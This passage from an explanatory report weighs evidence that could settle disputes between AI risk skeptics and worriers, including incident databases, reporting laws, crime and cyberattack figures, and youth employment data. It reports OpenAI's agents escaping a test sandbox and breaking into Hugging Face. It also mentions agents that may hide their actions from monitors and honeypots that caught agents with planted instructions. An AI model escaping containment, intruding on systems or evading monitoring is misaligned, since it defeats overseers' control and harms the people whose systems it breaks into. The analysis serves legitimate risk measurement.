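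Attempts are also hard to define. Khlaaf's objection shows that people can agree on everything the agents did and still disagree about whether the agents were trying to do anything. A rule could avoid this dispute by specifying actions instead of motives. For example, it could count only cases where a model copied its weights to a computer it had no permission to use, without any instruction to copy itself, survive or break into other systems. Fudan's experiments and Palisade's tests would not count, and neither would the Hugging Face attack as OpenAI describes it.

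Sustained survival would be much stronger evidence for both camps. A system that kept running for a month while its developer, cloud companies and the police tried to remove it would contradict most of James's objections and challenge Narayanan's confidence in gradually improving defenses. But this evidence would come late, and worriers would say that the event they wanted to prevent had already begun.

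Evaluators could get earlier warning by measuring how long people take to notice and stop unauthorized activity, instead of waiting for them to fail. The agents' first known message in the store dates from May 12, 2026. One OpenAI team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the company did not start its full response until July 19, 68 days after that message. This measure would be continuous and tied to real events, as Narayanan asked, and it would include the removal time that replication tests leave out. Worriers would expect the response time to lengthen as models got better at hiding, while skeptics would expect it to shorten as defenders gained experience. The measure would need a correction for undiscovered cases, and companies would have to report the embarrassing ones.

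## Counts of AI incidents

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because the two companies involved chose to disclose it. One disclosed attack doesn't show whether such events are becoming more common. That requires a count with rules about what to include. An incident count resembles the evidence Narayanan asked Cotra for, since it is continuous and concerns real events. But it also depends on how much people use AI and how hard anyone looks for harm, so both camps can dispute it.

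### Collections built from news reports

The AI Incident Database collects news stories about cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a story, and editors decide whether it gets a numbered entry. Stanford University's annual AI Index gives 362 incidents for 2025, according to Globaia, which keeps a smaller list of its own. The previous edition of the index gave 233 for 2024, so the count rose by about 55%. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the count had grown by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024.

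These totals keep changing. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the editors also add incidents to past years. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), the database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026. Of the first 122, only 41 have an incident date in those three months, and the oldest is from 2020. At least 15 of the 148, about a tenth, concern Kosovo, because reports about an election there prompted Atherton, one of the editors, to work backward through the local news. He warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

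The entries also differ widely in severity, but each adds one to the total. One concerns a name-reading system that skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony. Another concerns a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. The largest group in the batch is scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, while 11 entries involve AI agents, hacking or similar misuse. MIT classified the whole database and found that only 2% of incidents occurred before the system's release, and that the most common type of system was one for making fake videos. The database therefore mostly records what people do with released products, and contains little about what happens inside AI companies, where many worriers expect the danger to start.

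The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates the search for incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have led to harm. The OECD used a different method before November 2024, described in its *Event Registry data*, so a jump in the counts around that date might come from the change in method. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the monitor to compare 14 themes by their share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall even when its incidents increase, if incidents in the other themes increase faster.

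### Reports that the law requires

A legal duty to report could reveal events that journalists never hear about. The main reporting laws differ in whom they cover and when they apply.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | In force since January 2026 |
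| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, powerful general-purpose models | Their developers | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, "high-risk" uses such as hiring | Companies that supply the systems | Usually 15 days, less for deaths | Originally due in August 2026; the EU has moved to postpone most high-risk rules to December 2027 |

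Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Even the broadest reporting duty in the table would not cover most of the entries in the AI Incident Database, since MIT's classification puts only 26% of the database's entries in the EU's high-risk class.

California's SB 53 has the clearest definition of an AI incident so far. It covers "critical safety incidents", which include deaths and injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California Assembly puts the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke that behavior.

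The Hugging Face attack did not qualify under SB 53, California's AI law. A state official told a hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The attack did not kill or injure anyone, and it took place during a safety evaluation, which KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes. At the hearing, the chair of the responsible committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Mission Local also describes a May incident, which Reuters later uncovered, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The law did not cover that incident either.

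Developers and members of the public file confidential reports through a state website, which Cal OES describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state has published no count there, and it must produce anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027. If the first summary contains no incidents, a skeptic could take that as good news, but a worrier could point out that the summer's most alarming event would not have appeared in it.

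OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, Constantin reported in August (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The two AI laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September concern auditors, not incident reports (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), still lists sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California has to secure.

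### The three quantities behind a count

Every total of this kind is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × chance of being reported

Exposure is the amount of AI use during which an incident could occur. The true rate is the number of incidents per unit of use, and the last term is the share of incidents that get recorded.

Suppose recorded incidents rise by 50% in a year when the use of AI grows fivefold. If the chance that an incident is recorded stays the same, the true rate of incidents per use is now 1.5/5, or 0.3 times what it was, a fall of 70%. If that chance has doubled, the true rate is 1.5/(5 × 2), or 0.15 times what it was, a fall of 85%. If the chance has halved, perhaps because journalists no longer find AI mistakes newsworthy, the true rate has fallen by only 40%.

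A change in reporting can also create a trend or hide one. If AI use and the true incident rate stay the same but the share of incidents reported doubles, the count doubles too, even though AI is no more dangerous. If the true rate halves while reporting doubles, the count stays flat and hides the improvement. Halved reporting can likewise hide a doubling of the true rate.

Even if people knew all three quantities, they would still disagree about which one matters. In the first example, each use of AI is 70% safer but there are 50% more incidents. A skeptic will cite the rate per use, as people do for air travel. A worrier can answer that a catastrophe only has to happen once, so the rate should be multiplied by the number of uses.

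### What people know about exposure

Robotaxis come closest to having a proper incident rate. US regulators require their operators to report crashes, and Waymo publishes how many miles its cars have driven without a human driver. At least six of the 148 new database entries involve Waymo, and an analyst could compare that count with the miles driven.

For chatbots, the rate of incidents depends on how use is measured. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million in October. Google said that its systems went from processing 9.7 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a month in April 2024 to 480 trillion a year later, about a fiftyfold increase. If recorded incidents rose by 55% while use doubled, incidents per unit of use fell by 22%. If use instead grew fiftyfold, they fell by 97%. Neither measure suits every harm. Counting weekly users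 might suit harm to people who confide in a chatbot, but it is useless for agents that work unattended.

For loss of control, the most relevant exposure is the time that agents spend with access to real computers, including those inside AI companies. Companies seldom publish this figure. Anthropic came close in July, when a search of its security tests found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one in 47,000. But the company later found an incident it had missed, so even a company searching its own records can undercount incidents.

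### A week of outages

People have to agree on which events AI caused before they can calculate a rate. The outages of November 11 to 17, 2026 show how hard that can be. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the causes that had been disclosed.

Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 11, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had been installing since the summer. On November 13, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the US for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had outages on November 16, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had them a day later. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages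 were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said that neither AI nor agents had caused its outage.

AI still contributed indirectly to at least one of them. In October, organizations rushed to patch PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, after AI had helped find serious flaws in it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that this patching had left some systems unable to restart, and that this happened at the NSA. The NSA itself mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, expects this to happen again as AI agents find more flaws.

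If only malfunctions of AI systems count, the week had no known AI incidents. If the consequences of AI's discoveries also count, it had one, according to Clayton's account. A reader who went by the headline of Mathis (2026), *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, might count all seven. The patching may also have prevented break-ins, which an incident count would not record.

### What aviation and nuclear power do differently

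Air safety regulators define in advance what counts as an incident. In the US, a runway incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway, whether or not anything collides or anyone is hurt. An observer can count one without deciding what the pilot intended. The Federal Aviation Administration grades each incursion by how close it came to an accident and compares the total with the number of takeoffs and landings, which control towers log.

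Pilots and controllers can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a system NASA has run since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports promptly. NASA warns that these voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows what share of cases people report. Safety analysts therefore use the confidential reports to learn about causes. To measure rates, they count events that have fixed definitions and divide by the amount of traffic. Lists of AI incidents often have to serve both purposes.

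The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, which is roughly a year of running. Since 1979, its precursor program has also examined unusual events individually, estimating how likely the reactor core was to suffer damage given the equipment that had already failed. An event counts as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million. A harmless event can therefore score high if only one safeguard remained to prevent a meltdown.

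AI companies could define a near miss by what a system did, such as using login details without permission or altering the record of its own actions. The definition would have to include events during tests, which SB 53 largely leaves out. Companies would also have to publish how many hours their agents worked, so that running more agents doesn't by itself make a company look worse. They would need protection for honest reports, because at present a company can lower its count by not looking for near misses.

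Someone independent would also have to investigate. METR and the safety group Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission, but Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, even though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Air crash investigators in the US, by contrast, can subpoena evidence.

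Nuclear engineers understand reactors well enough to list the ways a core could melt and estimate the probability of each step. AI researchers lack comparable knowledge about AI, and better reporting would not provide it. Skeptics and worriers disagree about which steps would lead from a misbehaving agent to a catastrophe, so they would score the same near miss differently.

### Small incidents as a warning of large ones

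Even if the record were perfect, worriers would still say that a thousand scams reveal little about the chance of a disaster that kills millions. Simple arithmetic supports them. If AI caused 100 fatal incidents a year and each tenfold increase in deaths made an incident ten times rarer, an incident that killed at least a million people would occur about once in 10,000 years. If each tenfold increase made an incident only three times rarer, one that deadly would occur about once every seven years. A record made up almost entirely of small incidents gives little idea which figure applies to large ones, and a catastrophe with a different cause might not follow the pattern at all.

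Skeptics reply that a danger with no smaller precursors is speculation. In 2024, eight members of Congress made a similar argument against SB 1047, a California bill stricter than SB 53, calling the risks behind it "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks. After the Hugging Face attack, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." Two of the eight members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still wanted federal rules instead.

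Evidence from other industries offers some support to both skeptics and worriers. In 1931, the American insurance specialist Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many companies concluded that they could prevent disasters by reducing small accidents. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore tested a version of this idea in 2018 with records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments, and found that a later death was more likely at sites with more low-severity incidents.

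The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, shows how the reasoning can fail. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe. But slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so preventing them did little to keep flammable liquid contained.

A harmless event at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio turned out to be a much better warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they found the problem in time. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and the reactor core partially melted. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had understood the danger, but no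 clear warning had reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

These cases suggest that small incidents help predict large ones when they share a cause. If so, even a rapid rise in invented legal citations or fake celebrity advertisements should be weak evidence about loss of control. An agent breaking out of a test environment is more relevant, because it has already taken one of the steps that worriers fear.

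The forecasts from 2023 indicate which incidents both camps would accept as precursors. Large numbers of deaths are a surprisingly poor candidate, because the worriers did not consistently forecast a higher or lower risk of catastrophe if such deaths occurred. The two camps agreed much more about an AI system that sought power until its developers tried to disable it. Both camps' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe were about 1.7 times as high if this happened as if it didn't, though their estimates would still be far apart.

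A precursor analysis could record which safeguards failed in each case and which one worked. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's own safeguards did not stop the agents. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI realized only days later that its own test was the source. Skeptics can cite this case because a safeguard worked, and worriers can cite it because that safeguard was the victim's rather than OpenAI's.

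Worriers also have reason to distrust even a count of such precursors, because more capable agents might hide what they do, and recorded incidents could then become rarer as the danger grew. Skeptics can fairly object that on this view no count would ever be reassuring. Companies could reduce the problem by having staff secretly stage unauthorized actions and measuring how many their monitoring catches. If it caught 40 of 50, eight recorded incidents would suggest about ten real ones. That estimate would be too low if AI systems hid their actions better than the staff did.

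## Crime complaints, prosecutions and cyberattack counts

Incident databases mostly record what journalists reported, but prosecutors have to prove their allegations in court. A prosecution names a defendant, who can challenge the evidence, and the judgment stays on the public record. If a court finds that a man made abuse images with an AI tool, skeptics and worriers have little left to dispute about that case. But the number of cases is a poor measure of how much misuse there is, because most crimes never reach a court.

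Suppose people commit 10,000 crimes with the help of AI in a year. Police detect 30% of them, or 3,000, and recognize AI's part in 20% of those, or 600. Prosecutors bring charges in 5% of the 600, so the public record shows 30 cases. If better training doubles the recognition rate, the record will show 60 cases for the same amount of crime.

Estimating the number of crimes from the number of cases is even harder. Thirty cases imply 10,000 crimes only if all three percentages are right. If each could be off by a factor of two, the true number could be from 1,250 to 80,000. Convictions also often come a year or more after the crime, so they reflect what people did with older models.

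### What courts have established

In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no computing expertise, of creating a malicious program with the help of generative AI, and gave him a suspended sentence. The same month, a British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years for offenses that included turning photographs of real children into abuse images with AI-assisted software.

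A conviction also requires a law that covers the conduct. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's January 2024 primary. Federal regulators fined him $6 million, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. A count of convictions would leave this case out, although nobody disputed the use of AI. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing AI-made obscene images of children but let other charges against the same man stand. Rulings like that change how many cases prosecutors can bring, even if people's use of AI stays the same.

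Other cases end before a trial. According to police, the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He died at the scene, so no court examined how much the answers helped him.

No government appears to publish how many prosecutions involve the use of AI. One of the largest collections of court decisions about AI misuse, compiled by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, covers lawyers and litigants rather than criminals. It includes more than a thousand decisions about material that AI had invented, such as citations of nonexistent cases. A judge can easily spot a fake citation by looking it up, but it is much harder to establish that a chatbot wrote a fraudster's emails.

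Even a complete list of cases would do little to settle the dispute over risk. Skeptics and worriers both expect criminals to use a cheap and popular tool, so another fraud conviction is about as likely whichever side is right. A case in which AI let someone do what they could not have done alone would be more informative. Hayashi's case comes closest, but his program caused no known damage.

### Complaints and hotline reports

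Complaints arrive sooner than convictions and in much larger numbers, but most are unverified. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints from the public and publishes annual totals. Its report for 2024 listed about 860,000 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses. The report for 2025 listed just over a million complaints and nearly $21 billion in losses. For the first time, it also counted complaints involving AI, which numbered about 22,000, with losses of about $893 million.

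That is roughly 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses. The average loss was about $40,000 in the AI complaints and $21,000 overall. AI may make fraud more lucrative, or people who lose more may look harder for an explanation. The label also depends largely on what victims noticed. They may not suspect AI when it convincingly imitates a relative's voice, or they may blame it for an ordinary lie. The category was new in 2025, so the reports do not yet show a trend.

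There is a trend in AI-made child abuse imagery, but the largest published numbers are misleading. US law requires online platforms to report apparent child abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The center received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had been checking data collected for training AI models against a list of known abuse images. Those reports involved AI because Amazon found the images in training data, and they were not evidence that anyone had used AI to make new ones.

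The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, keeps a narrower count, limited to material that its analysts have examined and judged to be both illegal and made by AI. They confirmed 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The foundation also searches for material itself, so part of the rise could come from searching harder, but extra effort is unlikely to explain an increase of more than 250 times. Skeptics and worriers would find this the hardest of the crime figures here to dispute. But it has little bearing on their disagreement, since a skeptic about catastrophe can fully accept that AI has made this crime much easier.

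### What AI companies report about their users

Police start from a crime and have to work out whether AI was involved. An AI company can read what a suspicious user asked its model to do, so it knows AI was used, but it may not know whether any harm followed.

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, which the security news site The Record described in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators set up a front research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. They also used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents. Some of the campaign's claims spread so widely that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets.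 The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention.

Outsiders can check an official denial as a sign of reach, which makes this description more useful than a count of banned accounts. It also suggests that impact has increased, since OpenAI rated none of the five campaigns in its first report of this kind, in May 2024, above 2 on a six-point impact scale. But OpenAI chooses which campaigns to describe, so a few striking cases cannot establish a trend. It is also unclear how much ChatGPT contributed. Front organizations, forged leaks and invented journalists are much older than chatbots, and the part of the Iranian campaign that most obviously depended on AI-written text had the least effect.

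Companies have described hacking in the same way. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Several security researchers complained that the company had released too little technical detail for others to check this. Reporting misuse can make a company look responsible, careless or impressively capable, so it has reasons both to publicize cases and to keep them quiet. It also can't see what users do after they switch to an open model on their own computers, so its count of bans could fall while misuse rose.

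### The attacks of autumn 2026

Japan has the best count of the autumn's attacks. Businesses there must report serious leaks of personal data. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent leaks, gives the number of reports involving unauthorized access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Number of people affected still unknown |
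|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 57 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 197 |

The daily rate nearly doubled between May and September, then rose fivefold in October. There were only 1,256 such reports in all of fiscal 2025, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The commission's figures are preliminary and leave out government bodies, as well as industries such as finance and telecommunications that report through other ministries.

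They also count reports, not attacks. If someone breaks into a contractor that holds other companies' customer data, the contractor and its clients may all report it, so one attack on a popular supplier could produce many reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press story, describes a November 13 attack on one provider, Plaid, that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, more than the number of reports the commission had received from April to mid-October. The same story cites a private survey that counted only 237 breach cases in November, so the survey must have used a different unit. It found that breaches at providers of this kind had stayed below ten a month until the summer and began to surge in October. Repeated reports of the same attacks may therefore account for part of October's jump.

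The commission has no category for AI, and the claim that AI caused the surge comes from other sources. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese website Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office said only that attackers may have used AI to research targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026).

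British and American authorities have been more definite about AI but have published fewer numbers. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns programs that let AI agents carry out an attack. Security teams built such programs to test their own defenses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figure for the rise, but reports that the agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. For now they are also noisy, which helps defenders detect them and makes AI attacks easier to recognize than they will be if the next programs are quieter.

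The timing of the NCSC's statements is a little puzzling. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin (2026) still reported no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the marked rise to September. The evidence may have taken weeks to come in, or attackers may have been using AI more without exploiting many more flaws overall. Outsiders can't check either explanation without a published data series.

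The FBI followed on December 5 with a warning about cyberattack campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI named no targeted agencies and announced no arrests. The FBI calls the attacks "SI-enabled" because a presidential order has told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". A count of official warnings based on a search for "AI" could miss this one.

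ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), reports that a scan of the internet between June and late November found 8,427 control panels for ARTEX, the program that worries the agencies most. About 90% of them first appeared after GitHub removed ARTEX on October 8, which shows that the removal achieved little. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers, so the total is not a count of criminals. ThreatRoundup adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

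A better measure would both count attacks and identify which ones involved AI. Palisade Research tried this with decoy servers, which look vulnerable and exist only to attract hackers. The servers contained hidden instructions that an AI agent would tend to follow and a person or a simple program would not, and an answer within a second or two indicated an agent. By the spring of 2025, the decoys had logged more than 11 million attempts to get in. Eight looked like AI agents, and Palisade could confirm two. Because the decoys stay the same, a change in the count would reflect a change in the attackers, not in how many companies were exposed or willing to report. However, agents could learn to ignore the hidden instructions, so the method would need regular updating.

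### Attacks that good practice would have stopped

The NCSC thinks organizations could have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw by following established security advice. None of the weaknesses were new, and attackers could already have obtained everything the tools gave them. In Japan, the government also traced several of the breaches to inadequate basic precautions, according to *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起* (梅林, 2026).

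This supports the skeptics' view that AI is a technology people can manage by ordinary means. If the remedy is to install updates and remove forgotten passwords, nobody needs to stop developing AI. But organizations have had the same advice for decades and often ignored it. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said they had "got away with doing tech on the cheap." AI agents make that riskier, because they can take just minutes to find a mistake that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

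Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to change slowly, which is awkward for their argument. Slow change should delay job losses, but it should also delay better security, while criminals can adopt AI without waiting for an organization's approval.

### Measuring the balance between attackers and defenders

Narayanan told Cotra in April 2025 that a shift in this balance toward attackers would convince him that some level of AI capability was too dangerous to build. He saw no sign of such a shift in any field at the time and thought cybersecurity was in "a pretty good place". He argued that one break-in does not defeat a system with several layers of defense, and that defenders can also automate the search for weak points. He therefore rejected the common argument that attackers must win because they need only one weak point among a million.

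A rising number of attacks would not meet his condition, because defenders might be stopping a larger share of them. Losses are a more relevant measure, but the FBI's totals combine hacking with scams that involved no break-in.

The time between the release of a patch and an attack on the flaw it fixes is a more direct measure. The security firm Mandiant found that the average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Most of that fall came before AI agents could do much hacking, so a further fall in 2026 would not by itself show that AI was responsible. How quickly defenders patch also matters, and Verizon's 2025 data breach report found that organizations took a median of 32 days to fully patch flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet.

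The two figures come from different samples, but together they suggest a gap of about 27 days in which attackers know of a flaw and many organizations have not fixed it. If AI cut the attackers' time from five days to one, the gap would grow to 31 days. If AI also halved the time to patch, the gap would shrink to 15 days. Attackers can save only a few more days, so most of the possible change would come from defenders. The gap leaves out flaws that attackers find before any patch exists, and AI may make those more common.

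The data for 2026 so far show a lot of activity on both sides. Horne said that the developers of Linux, the operating system on which most web servers run, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. A British pilot project that used AI to search government networks found hundreds of possible problems. Each fix makes software safer once people install it, but until then it can show attackers where to look. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organizations to expect a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

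NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) came out on December 1. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, even though nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. This is strong evidence about capability, but it doesn't show how well defenders would do with the same models.

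A contest could show that. Narayanan admired DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge because each automated system had to do the whole job of keeping a complex system secure, defending itself within seconds while rivals attacked it. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43, but they did not have to hold off automated attackers, so the result measures only one side of the balance. Repeating the Grand Challenge format with each new generation of models would give the trend Narayanan asked for, at least on the contest's own software.

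Experts who have studied whether AI favors cyberattackers or defenders doubt that there is a single answer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict, some favoring attackers and others defenders. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says any change in the balance could be "significant and difficult to measure".

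Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, thinks AI helps attackers more for now. Attacks suit automation because a program gets a clear signal when it succeeds and a failed attempt has few consequences. Defensive programs work on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to approve each step. In its annual report, the agency nevertheless expects the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders in the long run, because they own the systems and can change them, but only if they invest in keeping it.

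Some skeptics rely on history. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe points to earlier tools that both attackers and defenders could use, such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks. He argues that each tool raised the same fear but ended up helping defenders more. A worrier can reply that a person had to operate those tools, whereas an agent can do much of the operator's work. Kapoor and Narayanan discussed the summer's attacks by AI agents at length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* and sought a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers. They did so in September, before the surge in Japan and the British and American warnings. Neither appears to have said publicly whether the autumn's attacks meet Narayanan's condition.

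His condition also does not specify how long the shift would have to last. If Chismon is right, attackers are ahead because defenders have not yet learned to use AI safely, and a skeptic could treat the attackers' lead as temporary. A worrier would answer that new models are now released every few months, so defenders may still be adapting to one generation when attackers get the next.

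## Employment and wage statistics

Employment statistics depend less than cyberattack counts on who notices and reports an event, because governments collect them by fixed rules and publish them on a schedule. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), the US unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026 and has been below 5% since September 2021. Few skeptics or worriers would dispute those numbers.

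Near-term economic effects were weak cruxes in the 2023 study. One reason is that both camps can expect AI to take jobs. A skeptic who compares AI to electricity expects it to eliminate some occupations, as electricity did, and a worrier expects the same before more serious harm. Job losses are also weak evidence about loss of control, because a company could replace its whole support staff with chatbots that follow instructions, and an AI system could deceive its developers without having replaced any workers.

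Employment figures reflect more directly how fast AI is spreading through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this spread to take decades, so a sudden fall in employment across many occupations would be strong evidence against their view. Continued normal employment would be weaker evidence against worriers who expect AI to automate research inside a few companies before it spreads more widely.

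### How economists measure exposure to AI

Official surveys record what job a person has, but not whether AI has affected it. Most researchers therefore rank occupations by how much AI is likely to affect them and compare the trends at the top and bottom of the ranking, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains.

In 2024, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published a widely used ranking in *Science* that scores occupations by their exposure to language models. It starts from a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do that, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is roughly the average score of its tasks. For example, if eight of a job's 20 tasks score 1 and six score 0.5, its exposure is (8 + 3)/20,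 or 0.55.

The Anthropic Economic Index measures what people ask the company's model, Claude, to do, rather than what AI could do. It separates requests that hand Claude a task from those in which the person and Claude work together.

High exposure to AI does not necessarily reduce jobs. If AI makes accountants faster, firms may need fewer of them, or accounting may become cheap enough that more people buy it. Exposed occupations also differ from others in pay, education and how easily the work can be done from home, and any of these could explain a difference in employment.

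### Young workers in US payroll data

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), found a large difference among young workers. It used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The three Stanford economists first published their findings in August 2025, and the newest edition, from August 2026, includes data through June. For their main results, they followed the same firms from January 2021 and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure.

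Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in the data through July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

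The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because workers left or lost those jobs more often than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist their own work. Base pay hardly changed, but the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in some of the highly exposed jobs. The Canaries Dashboard, described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), now updates the employment figures every month.

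### Interest rates, overhiring and education

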